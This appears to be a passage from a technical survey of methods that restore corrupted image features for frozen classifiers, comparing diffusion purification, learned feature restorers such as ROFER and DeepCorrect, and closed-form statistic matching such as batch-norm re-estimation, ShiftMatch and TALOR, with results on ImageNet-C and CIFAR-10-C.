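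### Blur and fog

Corruptions other than noise violate the assumption behind Tweedie's formula, and blur is especially difficult. A denoiser can recognize noise because it adds fine detail that clean images lack, but blur removes detail, and the result can look like a clean image of something smooth. Bar and colleagues attribute their difficulty with blur to the fact that blurred images lie within the manifold of clean ones, so nothing pulls them toward a sharper version.

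*GDA* (2024) compares several diffusion methods on ImageNet-C. For the weakest of three classifiers, DDA raised accuracy on noise from 23.6% to 33.4% but lowered it on blur from 30.5% to 26.8%. DiffPure reduced accuracy on blur to 9.3%. The paper's own method, also called GDA, uses extra guidance from other models, including CLIP, and raised accuracy to 37.0% on noise and 36.2% on blur. For one of the two stronger classifiers, DDA lowered accuracy even on noise, from 57.6% to 50.4%.

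Fog poses a different problem for DDA. Its guidance preserves the broad, low-resolution content of the input, which survives noise almost intact. Fog is itself a broad pattern, so the same guidance tends to preserve the damage. Decorruptor can learn about such patterns from its training pairs. Its results with ResNet-50 at severity level 5 vary widely between corruptions:

| Corruption | No repair | Decorruptor, four versions |
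|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 41.2% |
| Fog | 19.1% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Motion blur | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Glass blur | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Pixelate | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| JPEG compression | 42.1% | 40.4% |

Decorruptor improves accuracy considerably under fog and defocus blur, barely changes it under motion and glass blur, and slightly lowers it under pixelation and JPEG compression. It also fails on more realistic fog and raindrops, which its simulated training corruptions do not reproduce accurately.

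## Networks trained to turn noisy features into clean ones

An image denoiser for CIFAR-10 predicts 3,072 pixel values, but the classifier needs only the features it computes from them. Several research groups have therefore trained a small module, the restorer, to predict clean features from noisy ones inside the network, while keeping the classifier's weights frozen.

### The common recipe

Let g be the frozen network up to a chosen layer and c the rest of it. Adding a restorer r takes four steps.

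1. Take a clean training image x and make a noisy copy x̃.
2. Run both through g, and record the clean feature h = g(x) and the noisy feature z = g(x̃).
3. Adjust the weights of r, and no others, to bring r(z) closer to h.
4. Insert r after the chosen layer, so that the classifier computes c(r(g(x̃))).

A general loss for the third step is

L = ‖r(z) − h‖² / d + λ [1 − cos(r(z), h)] + μ CE(c(r(z)), y)

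averaged over images and noise draws. Here d is the number of features, and the cosine term penalizes errors of direction. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. With μ = 0, training needs no labels. With a positive μ, the gradient passes through the frozen layers in c, so the restorer also learns which feature errors change decisions. This can counteract the tendency of squared error to produce an average of several classes.

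Tiwari, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage*, apply the recipe to pictures of burnt objects, with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0. Their restorer computes r(z) = z + Δ(z), where Δ is zero at the start of training, so the restorer initially leaves the features unchanged. Training on about 2,000 pairs took an hour on one graphics card because they computed the features in advance. With synthetic noise, a researcher can store the clean features but has to recompute the noisy ones for each new draw of noise.

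The comparison of losses shows that feature distance and usefulness are only loosely connected. The tests used Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts pictures. The matching task used the model's features to find the undamaged picture of the same object in a gallery.

| Training loss | Cosine distance to clean feature | Matched correctly | Object named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.260 | 74.6% | 32.7% |
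| Squared error on normalized features | 0.030 | 57.8% | 36.5% |
| Squared error | 0.027 | 83.2% | 36.8% |
| Squared error plus 0.1 × cosine term | 0.025 | 85.3% | 37.3% |

Every version of the network removed about nine tenths of the cosine distance between noisy and clean features, but raised object classification accuracy by less than five percentage points. The version that normalized features before comparing them, which discards their size, made matching worse than no repair.

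### Correcting only the most sensitive filters

*DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) is an older design that uses only the classification term. Borkar and Karam first measured how much each filter in a frozen network contributes to the loss of accuracy. They replaced only that filter's noisy output with its clean output and recorded the improvement. Correcting half of the filters in a single layer of AlexNet recovered much of the lost accuracy.

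They then placed small blocks of convolutional layers after the 50% to 75% most sensitive filters in each layer and trained these blocks with a classification loss, which does not require the corrected features to resemble clean ones. On ImageNet images with noise between σ = 0.04 and 0.39, average accuracy rose from 23.8% to 50.9% for AlexNet and from 32.6% to 60.6% for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18). Without noise, the unmodified networks score 56.9% and 69.1%. Blocks on the most sensitive half of a layer's filters did better than blocks on the least sensitive three quarters, so the gain does not come only from extra weights.

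BM3D, a classical denoiser, brought the unmodified AlexNet to 50.3%, only 0.6 points below the corrected network. The correction blocks have the advantage of handling all noise levels with one set of weights, whereas BM3D requires the noise level as an input. The blocks tripled AlexNet's computation, but a compressed version reached 50.5% with only 5% more computation than the original AlexNet.

### How ROFER identifies and repairs damage

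ROFER (robust feature rectification) first estimates how an image was corrupted, then repairs its features. In *Robust Feature Rectification of Pretrained Vision Models for Object Recognition*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2023) insert it after the first max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small region of a feature map.

Three convolutional layers first condense the noisy feature. From the result, one small network estimates the probability of each type of corruption and of no corruption, and another estimates a strength for each type. ROFER selects one type and sets all other strengths to zero. A further network turns this list of strengths into a set of 3×3 filters, which become the first layer of a convolutional network that outputs the repaired feature. For a layer with 64 channels, this set contains 36,864 weights. Two pictures with the same estimated type and strength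 get the same filters, whatever they show.

The training loss adds three terms:

L = L_type + L_strength + [ ‖r(z) − h‖² − 10 cos(r(z), h) ]

L_type is a cross-entropy over corruption types, and L_strength is the absolute error in the predicted strength of the corruption present. Zhou and colleagues therefore need to know the type and strength of the corruption they applied to each training image, but not what the image shows.

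They generated their own corrupted images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's method instead of using the released CIFAR-10-C files. They trained their classifiers only on clean CIFAR-10 images, and trained ROFER on CIFAR-100, a related data set with 100 classes, before testing it on CIFAR-10. Training ROFER on different images from the classifiers is a sensible precaution, because a classifier may separate the classes better on its own training images than on new ones, which would make ROFER's training targets unrealistically well separated.

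For single corruptions, ROFER was trained at severity levels 2 and 4 and tested at all five. The abstract reports a 5% advantage over earlier methods, but the paper shows the accuracies for each level only as curves. The only exact result for Gaussian noise comes from a separate experiment at level 3, where AlexNet with ROFER classified 66.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. This is 9.4 points below the 76.2% that AlexNet without repair scores on clean images. In that experiment, the noise level was known and was the same in training and testing.

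### Several corruptions in one picture

A real picture can be blurred, noisy and low in contrast at once. ROFER handles this by repeating its two stages, removing one corruption at a time until the estimator classifies the feature as clean. Always choosing the most probable corruption type is risky because ROFER is trained only on pictures with a single corruption, and corruptions look different when they overlap. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a beam search. At each step, ROFER repairs the feature for each of two corruption types and continues from both results, then keeps the best one at the end.

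The main test combined Gaussian blur, motion blur, low contrast, Gaussian noise and impulse noise in random order. It compared ROFER with the feature de-drifting module (FDM) from *Deep Degradation Prior for Low-Quality Image Classification* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020). FDM maps noisy early-layer features to clean ones without first identifying the damage. Each cell below gives percent accuracy with no repair / FDM / ROFER.

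| Data | Corruptions per picture | AlexNet | VGG19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 76.2 / 68.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 78.0 / 82.0 | 88.4 / 82.3 / 88.0 |
| | up to 2 | 27.3 / 28.2 / 40.3 | 24.6 / 25.7 / 38.7 | 30.2 / 31.4 / 43.5 |
| | up to 3 | 17.3 / 17.5 / 29.4 | 16.7 / 16.4 / 26.3 | 17.8 / 18.0 / 29.6 |
| | up to 5 | 11.6 / 11.7 / 18.1 | 11.1 / 11.2 / 17.7 | 11.3 / 11.4 / 18.7 |
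| Tiny-ImageNet | none | 30.6 / 17.4 / 24.4 | 46.6 / 29.0 / 41.9 | 54.8 / 38.7 / 51.4 |
| | up to 2 | 5.5 / 5.9 / 11.2 | 4.6 / 5.0 / 11.1 | 6.8 / 7.1 / 12.2 |
| | up to 3 | 2.5 / 2.6 / 5.0 | 2.4 / 2.6 / 5.1 | 2.7 / 2.7 / 5.3 |
| | up to 5 | 0.7 / 0.8 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 / 1.2 |

ROFER adds 13 to 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to two corruptions, but the result is still about half the networks' accuracy on clean pictures. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the last row for each data set is close to chance with or without repair. On clean pictures, ROFER lowers accuracy by at most 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.4 to 6.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues call this effect minor, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for Tiny-ImageNet.

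ROFER's advantage is smaller against stronger competitors. In a second test, ROFER scored 43.6% with AlexNet on CIFAR-10 pictures with up to three corruptions (Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression). ENT, which trains the classifier on its own predicted labels, scored 42.4%. ROFER's result is more impressive than the small margin suggests, because it had trained only on single corruptions and ENT had trained on combinations. With VGG19 and exactly three corruptions, ENT was ahead by half a point.

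Removing the identification stage lowered AlexNet's accuracy on up to three corruptions from 29.4% to 21.0%, and removing only the beam search lowered it to 26.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit of the search to finding the right order of repairs more often, but their measurements only partly support this. With exactly three corruptions, ROFER followed the true order in 12.3% of cases with AlexNet and 25.2% with VGG19, while putting the three correct types in random order would succeed in one case in six (17%). With up to three corruptions, the search raised AlexNet's accuracy but reduced how often the order was correct from 19.9% to 15.0%, so trying two repairs and keeping the better result evidently helps for other reasons too.

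*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) also treats corruptions separately, training one module for each inside a frozen network. The loss combines cross-entropy with a contrastive term, which pulls a repaired feature toward the clean feature of the same picture and away from those of other pictures. The corruptions it illustrates, such as inverted colours and a 90° rotation, are reversible, so they lack the main difficulty of noise, which is that it can't be fully undone.

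### Using a map of the denoiser's errors

A denoiser makes larger errors in some parts of a picture than in others. Lin, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fidelity Estimation Improves Noisy-Image Classification with Pretrained Networks*, use an estimate of these errors to adjust a frozen network's features. At each pixel, the fidelity is

F = 1 − (1/3) Σ |x̂ − x|

where x̂ is the denoised picture and the sum runs over the three colours. F is 1 wherever the denoiser recovered the pixel exactly. The clean picture x is unavailable in use, so a second network estimates the map.

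The classifier receives the denoised picture. At its input and before each pooling layer, the method replaces a feature v with

2 sigmoid(m) × v + a

where small trained networks compute m and a from the map. The factor lies between 0 and 2, so it can weaken or strengthen a feature. Other modules adjust whole channels at the end, and an optional final step blends the adjusted features with the original ones. As in *DeepCorrect*, class labels guide the training.

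*Learning Degraded Image Classification with Restoration Data Fidelity* (Lin, 2021) gives the most complete results for Gaussian noise, using ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories.

| Method | Clean | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, noisy picture | 83.2% | 62.8% | 30.2% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Frozen network, denoised picture | 83.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 56.1% | 30.3% |
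| Estimated fidelity map | 83.2% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| True fidelity map | 82.3% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| Retrained on noisy pictures | 79.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Retrained on denoised pictures | 80.9% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

At σ = 0.1, the method with an estimated map recovers 82% of the lost accuracy, compared with 71% for the denoiser alone. At σ = 0.5, they recover 70% and 35%. Clean accuracy does not fall at either noise level. CIFAR-10-C's strongest Gaussian noise also has σ = 0.1, but these photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the same noise harms them less.

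The method also works when the noise is uneven. When σ rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 across the image, its accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 65.7% for the denoiser alone and 73.9% for the network retrained on noise.

The results with the true map are too optimistic as evidence of what a better estimator could achieve, which is how Lin sees them. Computing the true map requires the clean picture, and the map shows exactly how far every denoised pixel is from its clean value. No estimator can work that out from the noisy picture alone. The modules may be using this information about the picture's content instead of just giving less weight to unreliable regions. At σ = 0.5, removing the added term a lowered accuracy with the true map from 72.4% to 67.4%, while removing the multiplication lowered it only to 70.3%, which suggests that they are.

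### Matching features while retraining the whole network

A researcher can also train the entire network to compute clean features from corrupted pictures. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Feature Distillation with Uncertainty Modeling for Degraded Image Recognition*, start from a network trained on clean pictures and use its clean features as targets. The loss combines classification errors on clean and corrupted pictures with a feature term,

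‖h − ĥ‖² / (2θ²) + log θ²

where ĥ is the feature that the network computes from the corrupted picture. A temporary branch estimates θ, the expected size of the error, for each part of the feature. The second part of the formula keeps θ from growing without limit.

The formula gives less weight to regions that are hard to recover, although the abstract describes it as giving them more. A region with θ = 2 has a quarter of the weight of a region with θ = 1. The benefit is probably that the network is under less pressure to fit details that the corruption has destroyed.

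Training used the 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage, and the test added the four extra corruptions. All rows use ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean | 15 corruptions used in training | 4 corruptions not used | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 76.8% | 39.2% | 47.1% | 76.5% |
| FDM added to a trained network | 72.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 62.8% |
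| Fine-tuning on labels only | 75.1% | 58.4% | – | 51.3% |
| With feature matching | 75.8% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| With feature matching and θ | 76.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 46.4% |

Fine-tuning on corrupted pictures accounts for 25 points of the 30-point drop in mCE. Matching features accounts for the other five and recovers most of the clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning. The branch for θ is needed only in training, so the final network runs at its original speed.

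### Which layer to repair

Three groups compared layers and reached different answers. Zhou and colleagues found early layers best. In the test at severity level 3, ROFER gave AlexNet these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Repair after | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 66.8% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Third | 60.1% | 55.2% | 70.4% |
| Last | 54.2% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

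Tiwari and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-VL. They tried their module on either side of the merger, a layer that combines neighbouring visual features and converts them for the language model. The module raised matching accuracy from 74.6% to 85.3% when placed after the merger, but lowered it to 72.9% when placed before. Yang, Dong and colleagues also preferred a late layer, which gave 4.5 points more accuracy on corrupted pictures than an early one.

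The three results are compatible given which weights each group trained. Yang, Dong and colleagues trained every layer, so a late target also trained the earlier layers to preserve information. In a frozen network, the early layers discard some of that information before a late repair begins. Noise is also simpler near the input, where it is nearly additive and disturbs small regions, so a few small filters can remove much of it. But an early repair leaves some errors, which the following layers can amplify. A late repair acts directly on the features used for the decision, which may matter more in a large model whose last visual layers still hold a separate feature for each region.

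CIFAR-10 networks resemble AlexNet more than Qwen3-VL in this respect, so an early layer is the better first guess for where to repair features. However, an early repair takes more computation. In the 20-layer network of He and colleagues, a single 3×3 layer that repairs the first 16 feature maps has 2,304 weights but needs about 2.4 million multiplications per image. A linear repair of the final 64 features needs only 4,096 multiplications, but squared error on those features also penalizes mistakes in the 55 dimensions that cannot change the predicted class.

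### Restoring content, then channel correlations

Paired pictures are hard to obtain for real fog or darkness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Visual Recognition in Real-world Degradations via Unsupervised Feature Enhancement Module*, therefore train a restorer on clean and degraded pictures of different scenes. Their guide is the channel correlation matrix

G = F Fᵀ

where each row of F holds one feature map written out as a list, so each entry of G is the inner product of two maps. In the layer they studied, 802,816 feature values reduce to 32,896 distinct entries. When they plotted 100 clean, 100 dark and 100 hazy pictures, the features overlapped but the matrices formed separate groups. They call this regularity the deep channel prior. The three groups of pictures came from three different data sets, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the collections.

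Restoration has two stages. The first restores missing content with a pair of networks, one that turns degraded features into clean-looking ones and one that does the reverse. Passing a feature through both must return the original, and further networks are trained to distinguish repaired features from clean ones at three depths. The second stage adjusts the result until its channel correlations match those of clean pictures, with a penalty for changing the content.

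Training on 100 unpaired pictures raised VGG16's accuracy under the strongest ImageNet-C fog from 17.5% to 43.6%, but under the strongest motion blur only from 8.3% to 15.3%. On real haze, ResNet-50 improved from 42.8% to 52.2%, and VGG16 from 49.6% to 51.2%. Liu, Li and colleagues did not report results for Gaussian noise. In the first layer, before clipping and the ReLU, noise adds the same expected amount to the correlations of every picture, so the prior should apply there. But many different features share one correlation matrix, so matching the matrix does not identify a particular picture's clean feature.

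### Diffusion and flow models

A generative model could produce one plausible clean feature instead of averaging several, which might avoid the blurring between classes that squared error causes. Two recent methods come close to this, although neither repairs a hidden layer of the classifier. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) runs linked diffusion processes on the picture and on the class scores. It outperformed CARD, a comparison method that generates class scores directly from the corrupted picture. The paper attributes CARD's worse results to its relying only on that corrupted picture.

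*FlowDec* (2026) uses a learned flow to repair the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that encodes and reconstructs pictures. It then decodes the repaired code into a picture for a navigation system. It is closer to an image denoiser than to a feature restorer, because the navigation system still has to compute its own features from that picture.

### Inserted restorers compared with retraining

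Retraining on noisy pictures is the obvious alternative for anyone who has the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over noise levels.

| Test | Network | Frozen | Inserted repair | Retrained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and Karam, ImageNet | AlexNet | 23.8% | 50.9% | 48.9% |
| | ResNet-18 | 32.6% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, Caltech-256 | AlexNet | 13.1% | 54.6% | 52.9% |
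| | ResNet-18 | 22.1% | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| | ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 68.7% | 73.0% |

Inserted repairs come out slightly ahead of retraining in three rows and clearly behind in two. The wins call for some caution. Borkar and Karam trained the inserted blocks with a learning rate 100 times higher than for retraining, over the same number of steps, so longer retraining might have closed a gap of one or two points. In Lin and colleagues' AlexNet test, the repair reached 54.6% when it blended in the original features but only 44.5% without them. Lin and colleagues also tested *DeepCorrect* on Caltech-256, where it reached 21.9% with AlexNet and 45.5% with ResNet-50, far below retraining. The cause is unclear, but the data set has only about 12,000 training pictures, and the noise was stronger on average.

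The better method also depends on the noise level, which the average over levels doesn't show. In Lin's results for ResNet-50, the estimated fidelity map does better than retraining on noise at σ = 0.1 and 0.2 but worse from 0.3 upward. Retraining also lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about four points, while the inserted repair barely lowers it. The frozen network with a repair is therefore the better choice when noise is mild and most of the input is clean.

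Retraining has a larger advantage when the training covers many corruptions. In Yang, Dong and colleagues' comparison, adding FDM to a trained ResNet-50 gave 48.2% accuracy on the 15 corruptions, ten points less than ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered clean accuracy more. FDM is a small module at an early layer, so a larger restorer might do better.

Feature restoration can be combined with retraining. Tiwari and colleagues tested their module with an object detector on fire-damaged scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the module raised the frozen detector's score from 0.338 to 0.442 and the fine-tuned detector's score from 0.572 to 0.647. It left performance on undamaged scenes almost unchanged. Fire damage differs greatly from noise, but the experiment suggests that retraining leaves some feature error that a restorer can correct.

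### Wrong estimates and unfamiliar corruptions

ROFER depends on identifying the corruption type correctly, because choosing the wrong type produces filters for the wrong corruption. It would have to classify a foggy picture as undamaged or as one of the types from training. Zhou and colleagues tested unfamiliar strengths and combinations, but no unfamiliar types. The fidelity map has a similar weakness, because the estimate is least reliable under heavy noise, when the network depends on it most. Using the true map instead of the best estimated one improves accuracy by less than one point at σ = 0.1, but by almost 14 points at σ = 0.5.

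Retrained networks can be just as specialized. At σ = 0.5, Lin's network retrained on denoised pictures scored 67.2% on denoised pictures and 3.5% on noisy ones. The network retrained on noisy pictures scored 66.4% on noisy pictures and 55.6% when a denoiser cleaned them first.

A feature restorer can still work on pictures whose content differs from its training data. Wang and colleagues trained FDM on only ten pictures from a bird dataset, and it raised VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 37% to 55%. They chose to restore early features because a given corruption changes them in much the same way whatever the picture shows.

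Transfer to new corruptions is harder to establish. The full method of Yang, Dong and colleagues improved accuracy on all four corruptions absent from training, by 31 points on speckle noise, 17 on spatter, 9 on Gaussian blur and 6 on saturation. Of the four, speckle noise most resembles the noise used in training. A stricter test replaced the benchmark's corruptions in the training pictures with general-purpose image alterations from AugMix, DeepAugment or both. Adding feature matching and θ to that training lowered the mCE by only about one point, compared with almost five when the training pictures contained the same corruptions as the test.

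## Correcting feature statistics with closed-form maps

Trained restorers usually learn from clean images paired with corrupted copies. It takes less computation to calculate a linear map that matches only the mean and covariance of noisy features to those of clean ones. This requires no pairs or labels, but it usually relies on a batch of test images with the same corruption.

### Fresh batch-normalisation statistics

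The simplest correction replaces the mean and variance stored in each batch normalization layer with those of the test batch. Schneider and colleagues applied it to corruption benchmarks in 2020, when other groups were testing the same idea. Researchers in domain adaptation, which fits models to new kinds of data, had been using it since 2016.

Recomputing the feature statistics on all 50,000 test images of each corruption and severity level raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. The mCE was 65.0% with eight images at a time and 71.4% with a single image.

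Batches this small need the blend of stored and fresh statistics, which weights the stored values as N images and the fresh values as the m images in the batch. Without the stored values (N = 0), the network needed a batch of about eight images to match its unadapted performance. For batches of fewer than 32 images, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128.

A short calculation shows what the best N depends on. Suppose corruption moves a channel's mean by δ, and the batch supplies m independent values with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the mixed mean is then

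(N²δ² + ms²) / (N + m)²

The first term comes from trusting the old mean and the second from the small sample. Their sum is smallest at N = s²/δ², whatever the batch size. The best N is therefore 16 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and 1 for a shift of a whole standard deviation. The user doesn't know δ, which differs between channels, so any fixed N is a compromise.

Re-estimating the feature statistics does not help every network. It lowered the mCE of one model trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely improved, and a larger version of that pretrained model got slightly worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many images had already removed most of the shift in means and variances.

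### Matching the full covariance

BN rescales each channel separately, so it ignores how channels vary together. Three steps give a map that also corrects covariances. Let μs and Σs be the mean and covariance of the clean features, and μt and Σt those of the test features.

1. Subtract μt, which gives the test features a mean of zero.
2. Multiply by Σt^(−1/2), which turns their covariance into the identity matrix.
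3. Multiply by Σs^(1/2) and add μs, which gives them the clean covariance and mean.

Together these steps form the map

T(z) = Σs^(1/2) Σt^(−1/2) (z − μt) + μs

The new covariance is Σs^(1/2) Σt^(−1/2) Σt Σt^(−1/2) Σs^(1/2) = Σs, as intended. Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The inverse Σt^(−1/2) exists only if the test features vary in every direction, which is impossible when the batch has fewer images than features. The map then requires adding a small constant to the variances or assuming a simpler form of covariance.

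Other maps match the same statistics, because adding any rotation between steps 2 and 3 leaves the final mean and covariance unchanged. Matching the statistics therefore can't identify the clean feature of a particular image. Leaving out the rotation is sensible, since T then leaves the features unchanged when the statistics already agree.

Under Gaussian noise, T acts as a partial filter. In a direction that varies independently of the others, with clean variance v and noise variance n, it multiplies by √(v/(v + n)) instead of the ideal v/(v + n). T therefore weakens the noisiest directions most, but less than the ideal factor would.

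### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes, with clean values −1 and +1. It predicts the class from the feature's sign. Corruption adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and shifts both classes by 0.8, so the class centres move to −0.2 and 1.8. The network now misclassifies 34% of the first class and almost none of the second, for an average error of 17%.

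The test mean is 0.8 and the clean mean is 0. Subtracting 0.8 moves the class centres back to −1 and +1, where noise crosses the threshold in 2.3% of cases. The full map also multiplies by 0.894, because the test variance is 1.25 and the clean variance is 1. Rescaling does not change any signs, so the error stays at 2.3%. No further shift or rescaling lowers it, because the two noisy classes overlap.

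Rescaling can change decisions when there are several features. For example, suppose two classes have clean values of ±1 in one feature and ±0.2 in another, and the frozen classifier takes the sign of their sum. Adding independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each feature causes 4.5% errors. Restoring each feature's clean variance multiplies the strong feature by 0.89 and the weak one by 0.37. This reduces the error to 2.3%, close to the minimum of 2.1%, because the weak feature contributes less noise.

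### Correcting every layer or only the last

*Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) applies the closed-form map at every layer. Its method, ShiftMatch, treats each channel separately and matches the covariances between positions in the channel's feature map, which reflect how smooth or grainy the feature map is. The full covariance matrix for a 32×32 feature map has about a million entries, so ShiftMatch approximates it with one 32×32 matrix for rows and another for columns. This approximation also improved accuracy, presumably because the full matrix is hard to estimate reliably.

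The main test used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10-C. The network had no BN layers, so Wang and Aitchison imitated fresh BN statistics by matching each channel's mean and variance to its training values. The table gives the gain in percentage points over no correction, averaged over 16 corruptions.

| Network | Statistics matched | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Mean and variance | 1.3 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
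| | ShiftMatch | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | Mean and variance | 1.4 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| | ShiftMatch | 1.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Bayesian network | Mean and variance | 4.5 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| | ShiftMatch | 5.2 | 12.8 | 24.6 |

The Bayesian network averages predictions over many sets of weights that fit the training data. Without correction, it did worse than the ensemble on corrupted images, which helps explain why correction improved it so much. At corruption level 5, correcting only the means and variances gives 63% of ShiftMatch's gain for the single network and more than 80% for the ensemble and the Bayesian network.

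ShiftMatch is practical when large batches are available. Processing 10,000 images took 1.85 seconds with it and 1.15 seconds without it. It does not need the original training images, because clean statistics from 2,000 newly collected pictures of the same ten classes worked almost as well. On ImageNet-C, with batches of 1,000 images, ShiftMatch improved on fresh BN statistics in ResNet-50.

Wang and Aitchison proved that the map can remove some kinds of blur exactly, given unlimited images. These blurs multiply each spatial frequency by a fixed factor, which can be found by comparing clean and blurred variances, and the map divides by it. The proof does not extend to Gaussian noise, which adds an unknown random value to each frequency. The map can restore the right total variance, but part of that variance is still noise. Wang and Aitchison show their Gaussian noise results only as curves.

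Correcting the input alone worked much worse than correcting every layer. LinearTCA, the method of You and colleagues, corrects only the final features. It estimates the clean mean and covariance from the features of the test images that the network classifies with the most certainty, so it needs no stored clean statistics.

The formula You and colleagues give for the map appears to be inverted. With one feature, it multiplies by σt/σs, but matching the variances requires σs/σt. The mistake need not affect their results, because they found the map by gradient descent to avoid numerical instability. LinearTCA was therefore not a closed-form method in their experiments, although the network's own weights stayed fixed.

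| Network | CIFAR-10-C, no repair | Fresh BN statistics | LinearTCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.8% | 73.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.8% | 72.2% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.5% | – | 77.3% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer without BN layers. In the two residual networks, LinearTCA gained about 10 points, while recomputing the BN statistics gained more than 20, even though BN ignores covariances. This is probably because BN corrects features throughout the network, before later layers discard information. Errors in the estimated clean statistics are probably a smaller problem. On two data sets of photographs and artworks, replacing the estimates with the true statistics raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one point.

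### Predicting drift from minor directions

All the maps so far treat a feature's distance from the clean mean the same way, whether it comes from the corruption or the image content. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) try to separate the two in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*. Their method, TALOR, divides the final feature space by how strongly each direction affects the class scores. The main directions account for about 80% of the squared strength of the final layer's weights. ViT-B/16 has 353 main directions and 415 minor ones.

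Yang, Chen and Huang used paired clean images to replace only the main coordinates of corrupted ImageNet-C features with their clean values. This recovered 97% of the lost accuracy in both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Replacing only the minor coordinates recovered 39% in ViT-B/16 and 13% in ResNet-50.

In normal use no clean image is available, so TALOR predicts the drift in the main directions from the minor ones. It scales each feature to length 1 and writes a for its main coordinates and u for its minor ones. The estimated drift is

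d = ā + Rᵀ(u − ū)

where ā and ū are averages over test images. The matrix R comes from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients:

R = (UᵀU + λI)^(−1) UᵀA

The rows of U and A are, respectively, the minor and main coordinates of the images in a batch, with their averages subtracted. TALOR then subtracts d from a and leaves u unchanged. One batch of 64 images is too small to fit 415 predictors reliably, so TALOR averages its estimates over successive batches. The complete method fits two such maps and blends them for each image so that it can also handle objects that belong to none of the known classes.

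TALOR assumes that minor coordinates react to corruption but contain little class information, so any part of the main coordinates that can be predicted from them is probably damage. If the minor coordinates do contain class information, TALOR removes some of it along with the damage.

For Gaussian noise at severity level 5, the correction removed 30% of the squared drift in ViT-B/16's main coordinates. Subtracting the average accounted for about half of this reduction and the regression for the rest. With each direction weighted by its effect on the class scores, the reduction was 41%. TALOR removed 53% of the unweighted drift under fog but only 6% under brightness.

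Averaged over all 15 corruptions at that level, TALOR raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 49.8% to 55.9%, with batches of 64 images. This 6.1-point gain is a small part of the roughly 40 points that the clean main coordinates recovered. TALOR raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.7% to 21.9%, while fresh BN statistics raised a ResNet-50's from 18.2% to 32.1% in You and colleagues' ImageNet-C test. The tests differ because TALOR's batches also contained unknown objects, but the large difference between the two gains again suggests that correcting earlier layers is better when the network has BN.

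### Small batches and mixed corruptions

A batch mean is only an estimate. In the two-class example, its standard deviation is 0.40 with eight images, half the shift it is supposed to measure, and 0.10 with 128 images. The correction fails there with a single image, because subtracting the image's own value always leaves zero. Small batches give better estimates in convolutional layers, because each map contains many positions, although neighbouring positions are not independent.

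Besides mixing in stored values, a method can accumulate statistics as images arrive. LinearTCA does this. On a set of artworks, it scored 58.6% with one image at a time and 59.6% with batches of 1,024, compared with 56.5% without repair. TALOR keeps running averages for a similar purpose, and still helped with batches of 16.

Accumulated statistics reduce accuracy when the corruption changes. You et al. adapted ResNet-18 to CIFAR-10-C and then tested it on clean images. With BN statistics from corrupted images, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 63.0%. With LinearTCA's map, it was 91.2%, and removing the map restored the original accuracy.

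Mixing several corruptions in one batch can also nearly cancel the benefit. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severity levels of ImageNet-C, fresh BN statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. But Wang and Aitchison found that both mean-and-variance matching and ShiftMatch still raised accuracy when half of each batch was clean.

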